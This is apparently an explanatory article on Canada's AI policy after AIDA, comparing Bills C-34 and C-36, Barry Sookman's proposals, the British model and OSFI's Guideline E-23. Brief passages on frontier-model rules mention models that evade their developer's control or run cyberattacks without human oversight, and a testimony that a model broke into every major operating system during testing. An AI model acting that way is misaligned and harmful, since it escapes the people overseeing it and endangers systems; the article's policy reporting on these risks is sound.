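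C-36 would regulate AI in hiring and lending less than AIDA would have. According to Gowling WLG, the bill has no AI-specific part like AIDA. Suppose an employer uses a tool that ranks job applicants and rejects the lowest. As Solomon describes C-36, the employer would have to be open about the automated decision. AIDA would have put duties on the tool's supplier, whether or not any applicant complained. Geist doubts that C-36 will improve transparency before 2030.

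The largest omission is a general duty to manage the risks of AI systems. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's AI + Society Initiative, told The Logic that Ottawa had not yet explained how it would regulate AI tools themselves. The amended AIDA would have put duties on the developers of general-purpose systems, whatever their use. C-34 covers major chatbots, but a model sold for use inside other companies' software seems to fall outside it.

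For such models Canada relies on a voluntary code, which Solomon said would stay in place. By June 2026, 46 firms had signed it, including Cohere and IBM. The AI Safety Institute can study and evaluate models, but it is not a regulator and has no power like the one AIDA would have given the minister to stop the use of a system.

Internal rules still apply to the federal government's own use of AI, which AIDA also did not cover. Solomon said a public register lists about 413 uses. In the strategy, the government also promises to keep reviewing the Privacy Act, which governs how federal bodies handle personal information.

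Even the parts that Parliament may soon pass will take time to enforce. Martin-Bariteau expected the government to need at least 18 months after C-34 becomes law to set up the regulator, and said nobody could enforce the rules until then. In the meantime, companies will know that new duties are coming but not all the details, much as they did while AIDA was pending.

### The industry committee's study

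The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology also had a chance to say what should replace AIDA. According to its own records, it agreed in September 2025 to study the "opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in Canada's strategic industries", and Sookman testified for that study. The committee held its last meeting on the subject on 16 June 2026 and was expected to report in the fall, according to Nello Giuliani, a student volunteer at the disarmament group Mines Action Canada. There was no sign of a published report by early December.

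Legree (2026) reported on 1 December, in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*, that MPs from several parties were interested in a permanent House committee on AI.

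## The approach he favoured for a new law

Sookman gave the industry committee his proposal mostly in writing. He told MPs on 1 June 2026 that five minutes was too short for his recommendations. When an MP asked for them near the end of the hour, he talked instead about who owns the data AI systems produce. He suggested a special legal right in that data, similar to the one the European Union created for databases. His principles for regulating AI are in the submission he posted on his blog the next day.

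### Five principles

Sookman did not say that Canada needed a general AI law. If it decided to regulate, he thought the rules should:

- deal with "truly high risks to the public";
- cover the uses of AI and not the technology, which he expects to become as common as electricity and microchips;
- draw on internationally recognised standards for managing risk;
- give authority to the body with the most experience in a field, such as OSFI for banks or Health Canada for health care, while one department coordinates;
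- be interoperable, so that companies can largely comply by doing what their other major markets already require.

He added that "interoperable" did not mean matching the EU's AI Act. He would adapt existing laws and regulators where possible before creating new ones.

Sookman's principle about high risks is the least developed. He had criticised AIDA's drafters for not saying how much risk made a system high-impact, but his own submission gives a threshold only for catastrophes.

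His 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute was more specific about standards. It mentions ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses the risks and reviews its own controls. If Canadian law accepted that work as evidence of compliance, the company could reuse it in several countries. But meeting a management standard does not prove that a particular system is accurate or fair.

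The 2024 paper calls his division of authority a "hub-and-spoke model". Sookman admitted that strengthening existing regulators would take money and training, but he thought ISED would also need "massive hirings", and that its new staff would have to learn about every sector from the beginning. A single team might still be cheaper if AI specialists are scarce, but it would know less about banking or medicine.

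### The British model

Sookman told the committee that he had looked to the United Kingdom while AIDA was pending. He called the UK's combination of separate regulators and central coordination "a much better model".

The British government set out this approach in a white paper in March 2023. It wrote five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision) and asked existing regulators to apply them under the powers they already had. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, deals with AI in financial services. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, ministers rejected a single AI regulator because they believed it would hold back innovation and slow the response to new technology. The present government has kept the approach.

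The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* describes a coordinating team inside government that assesses risks across sectors. Several regulators also launched a joint advisory service for companies.

The British model addresses some of Sookman's complaints about AIDA better than others. It avoids concentrating authority in one ministry, but its five principles are not in any statute, so Parliament has not voted on them. Sookman had accused AIDA's drafters of leaving too much to the executive. Each British regulator at least works within limits Parliament has already set for its field.

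In 2024 he also praised the guiding principles in a draft British AI bill. He probably meant the private member's bill that Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, introduced in 2023. The bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps between them. Holmes (2026) was still arguing for it in February 2026, in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*.

The British government has promised its own bill for the most advanced models, but *Part 1*, a guide by the law firm RPC, reports repeated delays and no published draft. In May 2026 ministers announced a different measure, the Regulating for Growth Bill. Bacudo (2026), in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*, says it would let departments revise or repeal regulations they consider outdated or burdensome.

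British critics worry about fragmented oversight and non-binding principles. One expert quoted in Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* thought existing regulators could manage for now, but only if the government clearly separated ordinary risks from those that need central action. Sookman makes a similar distinction by treating frontier models as an exception.

### What changed after 2024

In June 2024, Sookman recommended that Canada "wait and see" and follow larger trading partners such as the United States and the UK. When Ted Falk reminded him of this two years later, he said, "My view has not changed." According to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, he argued that Parliament should promote innovation instead of introducing an AI bill while countries still disagreed about the right model.

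In the same answer he said the government should "pick and choose" narrower measures, as US states had done. He named the protection of children online, transparency in certain cases and potential catastrophes. Some of this matched his earlier views. In 2024 he had wanted Parliament to deal with harmful online content in a separate law and had complained that the AIDA amendments did nothing about deepfakes.

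The bigger change was in the United States. In 2024 Sookman described President Biden's executive order, which told federal agencies to develop safety standards and concentrated on powerful models that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that could evade human control. President Trump's 2025 order made American dominance the priority and dropped any mention of developing safety regulations, according to National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy*. By June 2026 Sookman was describing federal policy as "hands off" and taking his examples from the states, so following the United States now meant choosing among state laws.

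Canada's current policy is fairly close to what Sookman wanted. The law firm BLG (2026) notes that under the government's AI strategy, businesses must still meet their existing obligations under privacy, human rights, consumer protection and sectoral law. Teresa Scassa told National Magazine that the government clearly had "no intention" of introducing a broad law on AI risk.

### A bank loan under each approach

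To see what the choice would mean in practice, suppose a bank buys an AI system from a software company to help decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate.

#### Under the amended AIDA

The system would have been high-impact because it helps determine whether a person gets a service and what it costs. The software company would have had the same duties as the supplier in the licence-checking example, and the bank the same duties as the employer. The software company's duties included testing its safeguards, checking that the system worked reliably and writing a manual. If the system contained a machine learning model, someone would also have had to prepare a "model card" with information set by regulation.

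The bank would have had to test its own safeguards. If it had reason to suspect serious harm and then confirmed it, it would have had to report to the AI and Data Commissioner and stop using the system until it had fixed the problem. But the guide from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry gives death and bodily harm as examples of serious harm, so an unfair refusal might not have qualified.

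The commissioner could have audited either company, but the minister would have decided whether to order a remedy.

#### Under Sookman's model

OSFI would take the lead, using its *Guideline E-23* (2025) on model risk management. The bank would list the loan system in an inventory and rate its risk based on factors such as its complexity and effects on customers. People who had not developed the system would review it, and the bank would monitor it for as long as it was in use. A riskier system would get more frequent and thorough reviews.

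OSFI's new guideline is final but does not take effect until 1 May 2027. Until then, banks have the 2017 version for deposit-taking institutions, which the new one will replace, according to Austin and Ariganello (2026) in *Client Advisory*. OSFI published its draft on 20 November 2023, eight days before the minister sent the committee his AIDA amendments. Two federal bodies were therefore preparing to regulate the same bank loan systems.

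*Guideline E-23* makes the bank responsible rather than its supplier. Financial institutions asked OSFI what to do about suppliers that would not share enough documentation, and Munipalle's covering letter to the guideline says each institution must make sure it gets what it needs. A large bank may be able to require this in a contract, but a small one has less bargaining power. AIDA would have put duties directly on the software company.

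The two approaches also protect different people. OSFI defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, including damage to the institution's reputation. The guideline tells banks to consider whether outcomes are biased and whether they can explain a model's results, but Munipalle writes that only models that carry risk "to the institution" need to be in the inventory. A system could treat a small group of applicants unfairly without costing the bank much.

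Sookman would leave that problem to human rights law. An applicant who believed the bank had discriminated could complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. But she would not learn from a refusal how the system treated other people, so she might never suspect discrimination. Bill C-36's transparency rules might help her, but perhaps not for several years. In 2024, Sookman proposed building up the commission's expertise so that it could also address bias while companies are designing their systems. Without that investment, his model would do less than AIDA to prevent discrimination.

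#### A lender outside OSFI's reach

An online lender that takes no deposits and has no federal regulator for its lending could buy the same system. Neither Guideline E-23 nor the Canadian Human Rights Act would apply to it. It would still have to follow privacy law and provincial consumer protection and human rights laws, but no regulator like OSFI would expect it to review the system before using it. The amended AIDA would have given this lender the same basic duties as the bank if the system was used across provincial or national borders.

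Sookman acknowledged to the committee that in certain cases no single department might be suited to the job. The coordinating department he proposed could notice such a gap, but he did not say who would then write or enforce the missing rules. For lending, the provinces might have to do it. He had argued in 2024 that most of the activities on AIDA's list already fell under provincial jurisdiction.

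### The exception for frontier models and critical infrastructure

Sookman thought caution was warranted for increasingly autonomous frontier systems and for AI that controls critical infrastructure. His submission defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
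- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

To meet the definition, which is the one in California's SB 53, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

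It excludes many harms. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not qualify, because a person carried it out and used none of those weapons. A loan system that wrongly refused thousands of people would not qualify either. Sookman would leave such harms to narrower laws or existing regulators.

He cites three state laws in this area:

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires, in Sookman's summary |
|---|---|---|
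| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of advanced frontier models | Meet safety, transparency, testing and reporting obligations |
| Montana, SB 212 | Those who deploy AI to control critical infrastructure | Have a risk management policy based on recognised standards |

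As Sookman describes them, the California and New York laws come close to regulating a technology, because a developer's duties do not depend on how its customers use the model. The laws are an exception to his principle of regulating uses, but they are easier to defend than AIDA's treatment of general-purpose systems because they cover far fewer companies and much worse outcomes.

Samuel Buteau of ControlAI, a non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, wanted much stricter measures than Sookman did. He told the committee the same afternoon that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into every major operating system and web browser during testing. He called for an international coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI, with countries inspecting each other's supercomputers. Sookman did not propose stopping development, though the laws he cited would make developers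 plan for such dangers and report incidents.

His list of state laws also covers political deepfakes, child safety, training data, government use of AI, automated decisions and algorithmic discrimination. Some of these overlap with what AIDA would have regulated. In writing, he said he was "not advocating for any of these laws specifically", only noting that many companies already had to comply with them. He was more supportive in person, telling MPs that a "plethora" of state laws would be useful in Canada.

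### Whether regulation makes people trust AI

The government has long argued that people will use AI more if the law protects them. Champagne warned in 2023 that Canadians would struggle to trust AI systems without AIDA. In its 2026 strategy, the government also treats trust as the foundation for adoption, as Promislow and colleagues explain. Evan Solomon told Osman that the new laws and their regulator were a "very comprehensive way to gain trust".

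Sookman rejected this. He said that people worry about AI's reliability but use it anyway because it is useful. He argued that organisations had adopted safeguards along with the technology because of customers' demands, professional standards and concern for their reputations. He added that the EU's stricter rules had not given it a measurable advantage in trust or adoption.

The available figures do not settle the dispute. Mark Carney said in June 2026 that only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI and that Canada ranked near the bottom internationally on trust. In a summer 2025 Leger poll, most Canadians worried about privacy and society becoming dependent on AI, but 60% thought it would improve efficiency. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Eurostat counts only businesses with at least ten employees, so the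 Canadian and European figures are not directly comparable.

Europe also offers little evidence yet on whether AI regulation builds trust or discourages use. The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so they cannot yet have had much effect on either.

Sookman's evidence shows that AI adoption can grow without a specific AI law. It does not show that such a law would have slowed adoption, or that distrust isn't keeping other businesses away. He cites the legal profession, which has invested heavily in AI despite the technology's errors, but lawyers already answer to law societies that can discipline them. The example therefore supports his case for experienced regulators better than his argument about trust.

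Others at the hearing also disagreed with him. Brian Gallant, head of the industry group Space Canada, said its members thought successful adoption would require safeguards and trust. CIPPIC, a public interest technology law clinic, criticised the strategy for relying on funding and voluntary measures, arguing that "trust requires law".

### Which foreign rules to match

Sookman argues for interoperable law because Canada is a small market. Companies launch first where the market is large and the rules are easy to meet, so a requirement found only in Canada could delay products or keep them out. Stevenson and da Mota make a similar argument in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*. They report that 85% of Canadian technology firms have fewer than ten employees and lack dedicated compliance teams.

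But they would include Europe. They want countries to recognise each other's assessments, so that a company that has shown its system is safe in one market does not have to prove it again in another. Some European rules could also pass Sookman's own test. Since 2 August 2026, AI systems in the EU have had to tell users when they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must carry a label, according to Global News' *Europe’s new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* (2026). A company that sells a chatbot in both Paris and Toronto already has to meet the first requirement in Paris, so copying it in Canada would add little work.

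Ignoring Europe could also hurt Canadian exporters. Scassa told the IAPP in January 2025 that the government had been trying to get the EU to accept compliance with AIDA's standards as compliance with the EU's AI Act. Without AIDA, she said, that effort was at risk. A Canadian company that sells loan software to European banks, for example, will have to meet the EU's rules whatever Ottawa does, because the EU treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Recognition might have spared the company a second assessment. The EU has postponed those rules, which gives Canada more time to negotiate, but Canada now has no equivalent law for the EU to recognise.

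In *Solomon's Choice*, Geist thought Canada would have to choose between following Europe and following the United States. The first could drive companies and capital to the United States, while the second could leave people exposed to harm without an effective response. Sookman's approach partly avoids that choice by selecting from US state laws, since several states regulate more than the federal government does.

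Sookman's approach also depends on US state AI laws surviving. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal state laws, but a court or Congress can override them. Sookman does not discuss this risk in his submission. If Canada copied California's frontier law and that law was later overridden, Canada could be left with the kind of unique requirement he warned against.
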